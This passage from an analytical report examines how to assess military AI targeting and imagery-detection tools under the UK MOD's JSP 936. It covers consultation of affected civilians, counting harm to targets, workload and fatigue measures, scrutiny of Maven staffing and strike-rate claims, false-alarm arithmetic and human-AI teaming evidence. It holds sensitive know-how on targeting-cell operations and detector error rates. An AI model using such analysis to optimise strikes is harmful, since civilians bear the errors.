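Developers should first check that direct contact with affected people is impossible. They often leave these people out even when no war prevents contact. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a study of AI practice, only 11 per cent of participants had involved affected people who were not users, although 32 per cent said their system affected such people. Expecting an effect on a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved it.

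*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, sets a much stricter standard. Affected people should identify themselves in response to an open invitation, and none of them should work for the organisations responsible for the system. A secret project can't issue such an invitation to people in a war zone. Its team could still ask refugees or former residents now living in Britain about roads, vehicles and daily life without describing the tool.

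People who speak for an affected group can get important things wrong. *Ask before you Build* (2025) describes an anti-trafficking AI project in which police, charities and survivors wanted different things from the technology. Involving survivors directly, "not just via proxies", radically changed the design. Many survivor groups also had good reason to distrust institutions, so the project had to build trust over time. Armed forces can expect at least as much distrust when they consult people they may bomb.

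Regional experts are usually the easiest substitute to find. They can tell developers what local farm lorries look like, which roads carry the harvest and when families travel. The MOD has some relevant knowledge of its own. Wavell Room's *The Logic of Human Security and Why it Matters* (2026) reports that the UK Defence Academy runs a course for human-security advisers. However, someone who knows a region well may not know a particular street, and their knowledge goes out of date when people flee. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that a US strike on a school in Iran allegedly relied on out-of-date data. Experts employed by the MOD may also hesitate to criticise a project that their superiors want.

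Civilian-harm records can reveal mistakes that an expert would not think of, such as analysts repeatedly taking a type of water tanker for a military vehicle. But they contain only what people reported and someone recorded, so they may omit near misses and families who abandoned their farms out of fear. They also predate the new tool, so they cannot show errors specific to it.

Humanitarian organisations hear from residents directly. JSP 985 encourages cooperation with them and notes that planners will need extra liaison posts for this work. In the training case *Humanitarian Assistance AI*, a fictional relief system has good overall figures, but aid recipients and charities notice that rural and marginalised communities consistently receive less. The case also raises the question of consent, because charities may have shared their data before anyone proposed to train AI on it. The difficulty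 is greater for a targeting tool, because an aid organisation that helps to improve one may lose its reputation for neutrality, and with it safe access to the people it serves. Organisations that refuse for this reason may be the best informed.

A red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, needs no access to the area. It could give the detector images of grain lorries, fire engines and buses under camouflage netting and count how many it flags. This would produce firmer evidence than an interview. But the team can test only the mistakes it thinks of, and it cannot tell how much each one matters to the people who live there, so it might put as much effort into empty lorries as into school buses.

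A team that uses several of these substitutes should record what it still does not know. "No information on who has moved into the district since the fighting began" is more useful to an approver than a confident statement that civilian impact will be minimal. Complaints could fill some of the gaps later. JSP 936 requires clearly signposted routes for redress where AI may affect human wellbeing, but families can hardly complain about a tool if they do not know it flagged their lorry.

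### Who attended the Defence AI Centre's workshops

The software company Kainos worked with Dstl on rapid AI experiments for the Defence AI Centre, the MOD body that helps the armed forces adopt AI. In a case study that the government published in September 2024, Kainos says it looked for harms in these projects by running "ethics and harm workshops", inspired by a Microsoft method called Harms Modelling.

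Each workshop followed the MOD's five ethical principles. With guidance from a data ethicist, participants listed a system's possible benefits and harms and ways to reduce the harms. The project team then reviewed these measures and added selected ones to its plan. The first workshop took place at the start of a project, and teams returned to the exercise at later stages. They considered misuse and use in unintended settings as well as normal operation. The results influenced testing, checks for bias in the data, and decisions about where a person should be involved.

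Kainos lists the participants as engineers, software architects, data scientists, quality specialists, business analysts, user researchers and managers from the project side, and subject matter experts from the MOD. The list includes nobody who would be subject to a system's decisions, and no humanitarian organisation or other outside body to represent them. It does not mention operators or lawyers either, though some of the MOD's experts may have been one or the other.

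The workshops consisted largely of what the toolkit calls creators. Such a group is well placed to notice a skewed dataset or an explanation that will confuse users, but is less likely to know that a lorry on a certain road is probably carrying a family. Security rules may explain some of the absences, but the teams could still have invited a cleared regional expert to argue for the decision subjects. The only limitation Kainos mentions is that teams must revisit the work as new uses develop.

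### Intended military effects and harm

Paragraph 55 of JSP 936 distinguishes harm from intended military effect. This addresses what may seem odd about listing enemy soldiers as stakeholders in a system that helps to kill them. Some distinction of this kind is necessary because the law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy combatants, and a targeting tool could hardly pass an assessment that counted every lawful attack as a failure.

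But a careless team could take the paragraph as permission to leave out the people being targeted. It could reason that if a missile crew's death is the intended effect, it need not be recorded as a harm. The "wider negative impacts" that the benefit of AI should outweigh would then include only those on everyone else, and the assessment would count the crew's death only as a benefit.

This reading relies on targets being identified correctly. If the tool wrongly flags a flour lorry as a missile launcher, the commander may strike it intending to hit a launcher, and the log will record the driver as a target. An assessment that excludes targets would then exclude him, although he is one of the people the human-centricity principle most needs to protect. The reading also overlooks changes in the number of strikes. The hypothetical tool flags more of the vehicles than analysts find without it,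 so it may lead to more strikes. A commander may want this, but whoever approves the tool should know about it.

Enemy combatants also keep some claims on an attacker. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, applies the MOD's principles to a British research project on a drone that helps medics prioritise battlefield casualties. The checklist gives priority to the most seriously wounded person, who may be an enemy combatant or a civilian, so a badly wounded civilian comes before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. The project seeks feedback from medics and not from the wounded, but its duties to the wounded are set out in medical ethics. A targeting team has no equally simple rule, though it can ask legal advisers how its system will treat people who are wounded or surrendering.

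The more defensible reading is that paragraph 55 affects how a team justifies harm to a lawful target, not whether it records that harm. Paragraph 52 supports this by expressly including targets among the people teams must identify and assess. For the imagery tool, the vehicle crews would have their own entry, giving the likely change in the number of people attacked, the confidence of each identification and the arrangements for anyone who surrenders.

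## Measuring the workload gain and the fatigue that may replace it

Assessors of decision-support systems are more likely to claim a lighter workload than any other benefit. This can mean that a unit needs fewer people, that each person's work becomes less demanding, or that the same people get more done. One system rarely achieves all three at once, and evidence for one may not support the others.

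### How to measure workload

People fill in the NASA Task Load Index just after doing a task, rating the task on six scales. In the simplest version, the overall score is the average of the six ratings. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Cloud-Based Mapping and Manual 3D Modeling* used this version with 48 people who prepared indoor navigation maps both by hand and with an automated tool. Their average score fell from about 63 with the manual method to 43 with the automated one.

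An average can hide a change that matters, as these invented ratings from one analyst show.

| Scale | What she rates | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and searching the task took | 70 | 60 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 20 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed she felt | 60 | 80 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did (a high score means badly) | 40 | 30 |
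| Effort | How hard she had to work | 65 | 60 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed she felt | 45 | 60 |
| **Average** | | **50** | **50** |

She is much more rushed and more frustrated than before, even though the tool seems to have made no difference to her. An assessor should therefore ask for all six ratings.

The index also records only people's own impressions, including how well they think they did. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the Maven Smart System at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. He might well have rated that task low for effort and mental demand.

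A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. While the analyst reviews images, she also does a small task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If she responds more slowly or misses tones, the main task is probably taking up more of her attention. But the extra task adds work, so it suits a trial better than a live operation.

Researchers can record physiological signs without interrupting anyone. Dstl has used heart rate and changes in the skin's electrical conductivity, and Gaetjens and colleagues report that Australian defence scientists are developing measures based on voice and eye movements. Such measures can show the minute when strain rises, unlike a questionnaire at the end of a shift. However, a faster pulse may come from fear, coffee or climbing stairs rather than the task.

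Time on task is the easiest measure to collect. It gives a fair idea of how many people a unit needs, but it counts an hour of watching empty desert the same as an hour of difficult identifications.

Dstl tried structured experiments with such measures on intelligence analysts and found the experiments less helpful than it had hoped. Few military staff are free to take part, so there may be too little data for statistical significance. Dstl accepts that urgent needs sometimes call for rougher, less certain evaluations. A team doing one can still combine hours with the six ratings and check whether the analysts' answers were right.

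### What managers do with the saved hours

The benefit of the hypothetical imagery tool depends heavily on managers. The tool cuts daily viewing time from 41.7 hours to 4.1 hours, the time needed to review 244 flags. If an analyst can view images for about six hours a shift, the unit needs seven analysts without the tool and one with it.

| Arrangement | Analysts | Tiles searched per day | Viewing time per analyst |
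|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 7 | 10,000 | 5 hours 57 minutes |
| Tool, with staff cut | 1 | 10,000 | 4 hours 4 minutes |
| Tool, with staff and search area unchanged | 7 | 10,000 | 35 minutes |
| Tool, with staff unchanged and a larger search area | 7 | about 102,000 | 5 hours 57 minutes |

If all seven analysts keep searching the old area, their day becomes much easier, but few managers would pay seven people to look at images for 35 minutes each. If the unit searches ten times the area instead, its output rises greatly and the analysts are as busy as before. A proposal that includes both six fewer posts and a tenfold larger search counts the saved hours twice.

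The table covers only viewing time. Analysts also write reports, work out why the tool flagged something and tell the supplier about faults, and some of that work did not exist before the tool arrived.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known staffing claim for military AI is that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. The claim appears to come from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET policy brief (Probasco, 2024).

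Probasco's brief has no target counts, times or error rates to support this comparison, and it cites no source for either headcount. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. She says that the details of Maven's use were not her subject and would be inappropriate to publish, so firmer unpublished measurements may exist.

The comparison also sets a cell fighting a war in 2003 against a corps that developed its use of Maven in exercises. That series, called Scarlet Dragon, began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The figure of 20 covers only the people in the cell, not those at the companies that helped develop the system, which numbered at least 21 and perhaps as many as 70. The gain also cannot be attributed to AI alone, because Maven gave the army easier access to satellite data and replaced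 a largely manual process by passing strike requests electronically between analysts, decision-makers and firing units.

Later versions of the claim are stronger. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) states that Maven reduced the personnel needed for the targeting cycle "to 20 from 2,000", citing the 2024 brief. It then uses "20 do the work of 2,000" as a yardstick for the gains AI might bring to ammunition supply and air mission planning. An assessor who finds the figure in several places should not count each as separate evidence.

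The claim is some evidence that Maven greatly reduces the staff needed for targeting in an exercise. It does not cover how hard the 20 people worked or how often they were wrong. According to Probasco, the general who championed the project judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. That is a sensible way to get useful software, but it does not show how the army measured quality.

### A thousand targets

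Claims about Maven's output are easy to confuse because several involve the number 1,000. Probasco reports that army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which includes dismissing targets as well as choosing them. Nobody had shown this to be possible. The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described these decisions as targets. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people working on separate decisions without a break would each have 72 seconds per decision.

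According to Manson's figures, as reported by GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. "Process" could mean anything from marking a vehicle on an image to preparing a strike on it, so it is unclear what increased fivefold. Manson also says the pace is quietly eroding people's ability to verify and cross-check.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and weapons are available and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. US officials put the total for the first 96 hours at more than 2,000. If both figures are roughly right, the daily rate from the second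 day to the fourth was about a third of the first day's, so the first day's count is a poor measure of what the software can sustain.

None of these figures includes the share of targets that people or software identified correctly. A rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets would be much less useful if most of the additional 4,000 were mistakes.

### One operator and seventeen vehicles

Australia has published more detail about its trial of the command system that let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. The estimate that the operator could replace 68 people assumes the usual team of four per vehicle, and the published results include no trial with full crews for comparison. DSTG's news item *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022) gives the number as "around 86", probably because someone reversed the digits.

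*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that only six of the 17 vehicles were live. In six live trials, an operator who already knew the system ran it while seven military specialists watched and rated it. The specialists ran it themselves in seven simulated, hour-long trials of 35 tasks each.

Operators did well on the measures used. Average mission completeness was above 92 per cent, and their answers to the commander's questions were more than 95 per cent accurate. They took about 100 seconds on average to respond to an intruder. Pongracic and colleagues describe the workload as acceptable, "with some shedding of lower value tasks".

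That qualification matters because the operators kept their workload tolerable partly by dropping tasks. In a real operation, somebody else would have to do those tasks, or the commander would have to manage without them. A full crew might have completed them all. Without a comparison with a full crew, nobody can tell whether the system did all the work of 68 people or only the most important part.

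Six of the seven specialists thought the concept could reduce the number of people needed. Their opinion is useful, but they were judging a research system that more than 100 scientists had come to demonstrate and evaluate. Gaetjens and colleagues also list the job of the sensor operator, who watches the video from a vehicle, among those a future system might automate. If the usual team of four includes that person, the calculation removes someone whose job the software had not yet taken over.

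American researchers have tested one person supervising many more machines. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes field exercises in which an algorithm estimated a swarm commander's workload from five components. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Yet IEEE Spectrum reports that in one demanding multiday experiment with robot swarms, controllers were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time. The findings are compatible if overload was frequent but brief. In an eight-hour shift, 3 per cent is about 14 minutes, which is tolerable unless a commander needs an answer about a strike during that time.

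### How fatigue returns

Automation can tire people by giving them too little to do. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to decline over a long watch. According to *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted drivers, very low workload may accompany fatigue and lost vigilance, so a low workload score on a questionnaire is not always a good sign. The drivers reported the lowest workload when automated steering switched on to help them during a distraction. In another condition, they monitored the automation until it made them take back control just as they were distracted, so an undemanding period ended in a sudden burst of work.

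An older experiment suggests that it helps operators to keep an active part in the task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. They also had a definite job to do, which some people whom a military keeps "in the loop" do not.

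Analysts who review flags may have the opposite problem, because the software removes the easy images. At 15 seconds a tile, an unaided analyst in the invented unit reviews 240 tiles an hour, of which about one contains a vehicle of interest. Many of the others are presumably empty fields or open water that she can dismiss at a glance. With the tool, she reviews 60 flags an hour, each marking something the software classified as a possible vehicle of interest. About 11 are real and 49 are false alarms. Her shift is shorter, but it has no easy stretches when she can recover.

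The false-alarm rate can also rise without warning. The tool normally flags 2 per cent of the tiles that contain no vehicle of interest. If snow or a new type of terrain raised this to 4 per cent, the analyst would receive 443 flags instead of 244, and the review would take 7 hours 23 minutes instead of just over four hours. A unit that had already cut its staff to one analyst could not finish the day's work. Soldiers using Maven told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance had degraded as the weather shifted. They worked with the developers to improve it, but an analyst has to review the extra flags until a fix arrives.

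Even a manageable daily total can overload an analyst if many flags arrive at once. If half of the 244 flags came in the hour after a satellite pass, one analyst would have about two hours of work to do in one hour, followed by long quiet periods. *Adaptive automation* uses the term "clumsy automation" for systems that add work when people are already busy and do little to even out the quiet periods. An assessor should therefore ask for figures for the busiest hour as well as the daily average.

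Software might relieve some of this pressure by monitoring the operator. Gaetjens and colleagues describe future systems that would detect a heavy mental load and then show less information, pass tasks to someone else or automate more of them. They point out that the withheld information might later prove vital. They also ask how accountable an operator should be for a decision made with less information on the screen.

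### When the automation fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, is the most useful summary of the laboratory evidence. It compares systems by their degree of automation, which depends on how much of a task the machine does and at which stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. Other things being equal, a system that recommends a strike has a higher degree of automation than one that only highlights vehicles.

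As the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved. But people understood the situation less well, and they did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

A trial in which the software works all day would therefore measure the benefits but miss most of the harm. To measure the harm, the team has to make the software fail. For the imagery tool, the team could switch off the detector halfway through a shift, without warning the analysts, and count how many vehicles they find in the raw tiles. The count would reflect any skill they had lost as well as the difficulty of suddenly taking over.

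Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with complex systems. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and behave in ways that no one can deduce from results on simpler tasks. They would rather build knowledge by observing complex work. This is a good reason not to apply a laboratory percentage to a targeting cell. Assessors can still test for the general pattern, though, and the possibility that laboratory results may not transfer is a weak reason to leave failure out of a trial.

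Newer studies have mixed results. *Teammates Instead of Tools* tested people on a simulated surveillance task with several drones. Participants correctly identified significantly more targets when software acted with their consent or subject to their veto than when they worked manually. The level of autonomy also affected workload and stress. Driving research is less consistent about workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found poorly balanced workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Comparable experiments on intelligence analysts who use current AI appear to be scarce, so a military team will need to collect much of this evidence itself.

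### Higher quotas and shorter reviews

Analysts may not get to rest in the time that automation saves. Once a unit has cleared 244 flags in four hours, a manager may reasonably wonder whether it could clear them in two. The risks of decision-support AI that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list include pressure to reduce the time or people available for complex judgements, and less time spent cross-checking.

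If managers cut the review of each flag from 60 seconds to 20, the daily total falls from 4.1 hours to 1.4. That saves 2.7 hours, or two-thirds of the remaining work, but it adds little to the 37.6 hours the detector had already saved from the original 41.7.

| Way of working | Calculation | Hours per day | Saving compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 10,000 tiles × 15 seconds | 41.7 | – |
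| Tool with full review | 244 flags × 60 seconds | 4.1 | 37.6 hours (90 per cent) |
| Tool with hurried review | 244 flags × 20 seconds | 1.4 | 40.3 hours (97 per cent) |

Those 2.7 hours all come from the time an analyst has to notice that a supposed missile launcher is really a grain lorry. If managers then filled the freed time with more imagery, she would make 180 judgements an hour instead of 60, with no more rest than before. The assessment should therefore record the review time on which its workload claim depends, and treat any later cut as a material change that requires a new assessment. It should also show how many more errors get through with 20 seconds of review than with 60, because even one mistaken strike could far outweigh a saving of 2.7 analyst-hours.

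## Counting the errors of analyst and system together

A supplier can truthfully call a detector 98 per cent accurate even if most of what its users report is wrong, because the figure measures how well the software sorts images. A commander sees only what analysts report after accepting some of the software's flags and rejecting others, so an assessor has to count the errors in those reports.

### Why accuracy can mislead

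The hypothetical imagery tool scans 10,000 tiles each day and sorts 9,796 of them correctly. It flags 45 of the 50 vehicles of interest and leaves alone 9,751 tiles that contain none, which makes it 98 per cent accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate, because it would be right about all 9,950 tiles without a vehicle.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that hurt different people. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, and may get a lorry driver killed. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and may leave a missile launcher free to fire on allied troops. Four other measures are more useful than accuracy.

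| Measure | Formula | Imagery tool |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Tiles with a vehicle ÷ all tiles | 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 per cent |
| Miss rate | Vehicles not flagged ÷ all vehicles | 5 ÷ 50 = 10 per cent |
| False-alarm rate | Flagged tiles without a vehicle ÷ all tiles without a vehicle | 199 ÷ 9,950 = 2 per cent |
| Share of flags that are correct | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 45 ÷ 244 = 18 per cent |

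Engineers call the last measure precision. It depends on the base rate as well as on the software. If the hit rate is the share of vehicles that the tool flags (here 90 per cent), then:

Share of flags correct = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

With only 5 vehicles a day instead of 50, about 2 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. On a test set in which half the images showed vehicles, 98 per cent of its flags would be correct.

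Such a test set could arise without any intent to mislead. The UK Ministry of Defence notes in JSP 936 that developers may need to over-represent rare objects so that a model learns to recognise them. If they then split the same collection into training and test images, vehicles will be far more common in the test than in the region. The assessor should put the region's real base rate into the formula before accepting a supplier's figure.

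Knowing which objects cause the false alarms also helps. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector with 89 per cent accuracy and 81 per cent precision. Many of its false detections were ground graders, which look similar. When the developers retrained the model to treat graders as a separate class, precision rose to 91 per cent. The detector is old, but it shows that false alarms can fall mostly on one kind of vehicle, and therefore on the people who drive it.

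All these figures depend on how well people labelled the tiles. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked experts and novices to mark solar panels in aerial images. Annotators missed real panels more often than they marked false ones, and did worse where panels were scarce. People labelling a rare military vehicle probably miss some in the same way. If the labeller and the tool overlook the same vehicle, the miss rate does not include it.

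### From flags to reports

The analyst's review changes both kinds of error. The number of correct flags that leave the cell is the number the system raises multiplied by the share that reviewers accept, and the same calculation applies to false flags. For example, careful reviewers might accept 95 per cent of correct flags and reject 90 per cent of false ones, while hurried reviewers might accept 98 per cent of correct flags but reject only 60 per cent of false ones.

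| Per day | Analysts alone | Tool alone | Tool with careful review | Tool with hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reported | 40 | 45 | 43 | 44 |
| Vehicles missed | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| False alarms | 50 | 199 | 20 | 80 |
| All errors | 60 | 204 | 27 | 86 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 44 per cent | 18 per cent | 68 per cent | 36 per cent |

With careful review, the unit makes fewer errors of both kinds than it did without the tool. With hurried review, it finds one more vehicle but sends out 60 more false alarms, and it makes more errors in total than analysts working alone. A manager who counted only vehicles found and hours saved would prefer hurried review.

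Reviewing flags more carefully cannot recover the five vehicles in unflagged tiles, because nobody opens those tiles. An analyst sampling the 9,756 unflagged tiles at random would have to view about 1,950 to expect to find one of these vehicles. At 15 seconds each, this would take about eight hours, twice as long as the day's review of flags.

The acceptance rates have to come from a trial with the tool itself, since people judge an image differently once a machine has labelled it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with about 80 per cent accuracy. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer, their accuracy fell to between 20 and 45 per cent. Applying the 80 per cent figure to cases where the machine was wrong would have greatly overestimated the radiologists' accuracy.

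Assistance can also help people reject false targets. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tested people who searched images for armed individuals. With a detector's help, both stronger and weaker searchers raised fewer false alarms. But stronger searchers were no less likely to look straight at an armed person and judge that person harmless, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

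### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In the invented example, careful reviewers and the tool make fewer errors together than either does alone. Experiments suggest this is not the usual result.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured on different scales, it used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

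The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
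| Classifying images of birds | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, an analyst's ability to do the work unaided matters even when the software does most of it. Human review would also probably add least where the detector is much better than the analyst, which is where a unit may feel safest relying on that review.

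Later evidence has not settled whether newer AI changes this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23, so the disadvantage might have been fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

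The newer analysis warrants some caution because AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its pooled results also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. The 2024 analysis may be the closer comparison for a detector that marks vehicles, because it mostly covers AI that classifies or predicts rather than generates. Neither analysis can provide an error rate for a targeting cell.

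An assessor has good reason to test three arrangements: analysts alone, the tool alone, and both together. Comparing the combined arrangement with analysts alone shows whether the tool helps, and comparing it with the tool alone shows what the analysts' review adds or loses. If the combination does poorly against the tool alone, that would be a reason to redesign the review, but it wouldn't justify removing the person, since law or ethics may require one.

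Dividing the work between analyst and system may be more promising than having both make the whole decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments. The imagery tool already divides the work to some extent, because it searches and the analyst judges.

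Combining two judgements helps less when both go wrong on the same images. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to prove how much shared error rules out any gain. Their results apply to methods that combine finished answers and confidence ratings, not to discussions that produce a new answer. Their simple threshold is exact only for accuracy close to guesswork, so it gives no safe limit for a detector. But a formula they use for the chance that both are wrong is helpful more widely:

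Chance both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose a unit adds a second careful reviewer and reports a vehicle only if both accept the flag. Each wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the 199 false flags. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 2 false alarms get through. If ρ is 0.5, about 11 do. If both reviewers always err on the same images (ρ = 1), about 20 get through, and the second review removes none of the false alarms that the first let through. Two analysts who took the same course and see the same machine label may be closer to ρ = 1 than to ρ = 0.

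### How errors multiply along a chain

A report from the imagery cell often becomes the input to another system, so its errors can carry over. JSP 936 requires teams to consider such cascaded failures. Suppose 68 per cent of vehicle reports are correct after careful review. A second system then links each real vehicle to an enemy unit and is right 90 per cent of the time. In 90 per cent of those cases, the vehicle is still there when the commander acts. The chance that the report, the link and the location are all correct is 0.68 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 55 per cent. After a hurried review, it would be 29 per cent.

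A second source can raise confidence again, but only if it adds new evidence. At 68 per cent, the odds that a report is correct are about 2 to 1. Suppose an independent observer is four times as likely to report a vehicle when one is there as when none is. The observer's report raises the odds to about 8.5 to 1, or about 90 per cent. If the second source only summarises the first report, the figure stays at 68 per cent.

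People can also make this mistake with a machine's advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists treated an AI's signal as independent of their own. They also gave it too little weight, and AI predictions did not improve their average performance.

Uncertainty tends to disappear as staff pass information on. If an analyst writes "probable launcher" and a language model shortens this to "launcher", the commander will not know that the analyst had doubts, even though nobody deliberately exaggerated.

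Keeping the software's confidence score on the report may not solve the problem. If half of a detector's training images showed vehicles, it might give a typical flag a score of 98 per cent, even though only 18 per cent of flags are correct in the region it now searches. JSP 936 recommends measures of uncertainty that each group of users can understand. For a commander, "about two in three reviewed reports of this kind have proved correct" would be more useful than the score, provided the unit has tested that figure in similar conditions.

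Language models can also invent plausible details, such as a false direction of travel, and even a low error rate matters in a long document. If each of 20 statements has a 2 per cent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. Checking three statements and finding them correct gives a reader little reason to trust the other 17 more.

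Some errors originate in the source material. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts told real images from AI-generated ones with 72 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. After 30 minutes of training, accuracy rose to about 82 per cent, and analysts dismissed fewer real images as fake. The gain is worthwhile, but a forged photograph would still have a fair chance of being accepted as evidence.

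### When conditions differ from the training data

All the rates so far apply only under particular conditions. They can change with the weather and terrain, or when an opponent covers vehicles with netting, parks them in barns or sets out decoys.

A unit may not be able to tell from workload figures that its imagery tool is missing more targets. Suppose new camouflage cuts the tool's hit rate from 90 to 60 per cent while its false-alarm rate stays the same. The tool now flags 30 of the 50 vehicles present instead of 45, the daily total falls from 244 flags to 229, and analysts finish 15 minutes earlier. Careful reviewers report fewer than 30 vehicles, and the unit might take the quieter day as a sign that the enemy has moved away.

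JSP 936 accepts that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside the operating context it was designed for, or error-free within it. It requires teams to test across that context, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it. For a detector, safe behaviour might mean marking snow-covered tiles as unsearched, so that nobody assumes an unflagged tile contains no vehicle.

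A human reviewer may not make up for the software's weakness on unfamiliar material. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. A trial of a military tool therefore needs to include the analysts and to use unfamiliar images as well as ordinary ones.

### What "Globally At Least Equivalent" can hide

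Besides the "Globally At Least Equivalent" target (no worse overall), the MOD's JSP 936 allows a team to argue that the AI's risk is no greater than that of the people or technology it replaces. This is reasonable, because a rule against any new error would exclude tools that make far fewer errors overall.

JSP 936 does not explain how to calculate equivalence. The same phrase is the English name of a French transport-safety principle, as shown in the *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* from STRMTG, a French government service for transport safety. The French rule, quoted in STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2022), covers overall safety for users, operating staff and third parties. For a targeting tool, third parties would include civilians on the ground. The guide also tells analysts to estimate risk from the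 worst case they can reasonably foresee. JSP 936's paragraph on equivalence gives no such instruction.

An average can hide that worst case. The table breaks down the imagery cell's false alarms by what the tiles actually showed, again using invented figures.

| What the analyst mistook for a military vehicle | Analysts alone | Tool with careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks, shadows and ruins | 30 | 4 |
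| Farm and construction machinery | 17 | 6 |
| Buses | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **50** | **20** |

False alarms fall by 60 per cent, so the tool easily passes if only the totals are compared. But reports that mistake a bus for a military vehicle more than triple. These errors are more serious than mistaking a rock for a military vehicle, because a strike on a bus could kill dozens of people rather than just waste a weapon.

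Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make the same objection to judging self-driving cars by total deaths. They quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, yet the public may not accept shifting risk from occupants to pedestrians.

Their argument also applies to the choice of baseline. An automated car may look safer than the average vehicle only because it has automatic emergency braking. Its self-driving software may still make it more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. If a unit receives sharper satellite images and a detector in the same month, fewer errors do not prove that the detector helped. The fair comparison is with analysts who have the sharper images but no detector.

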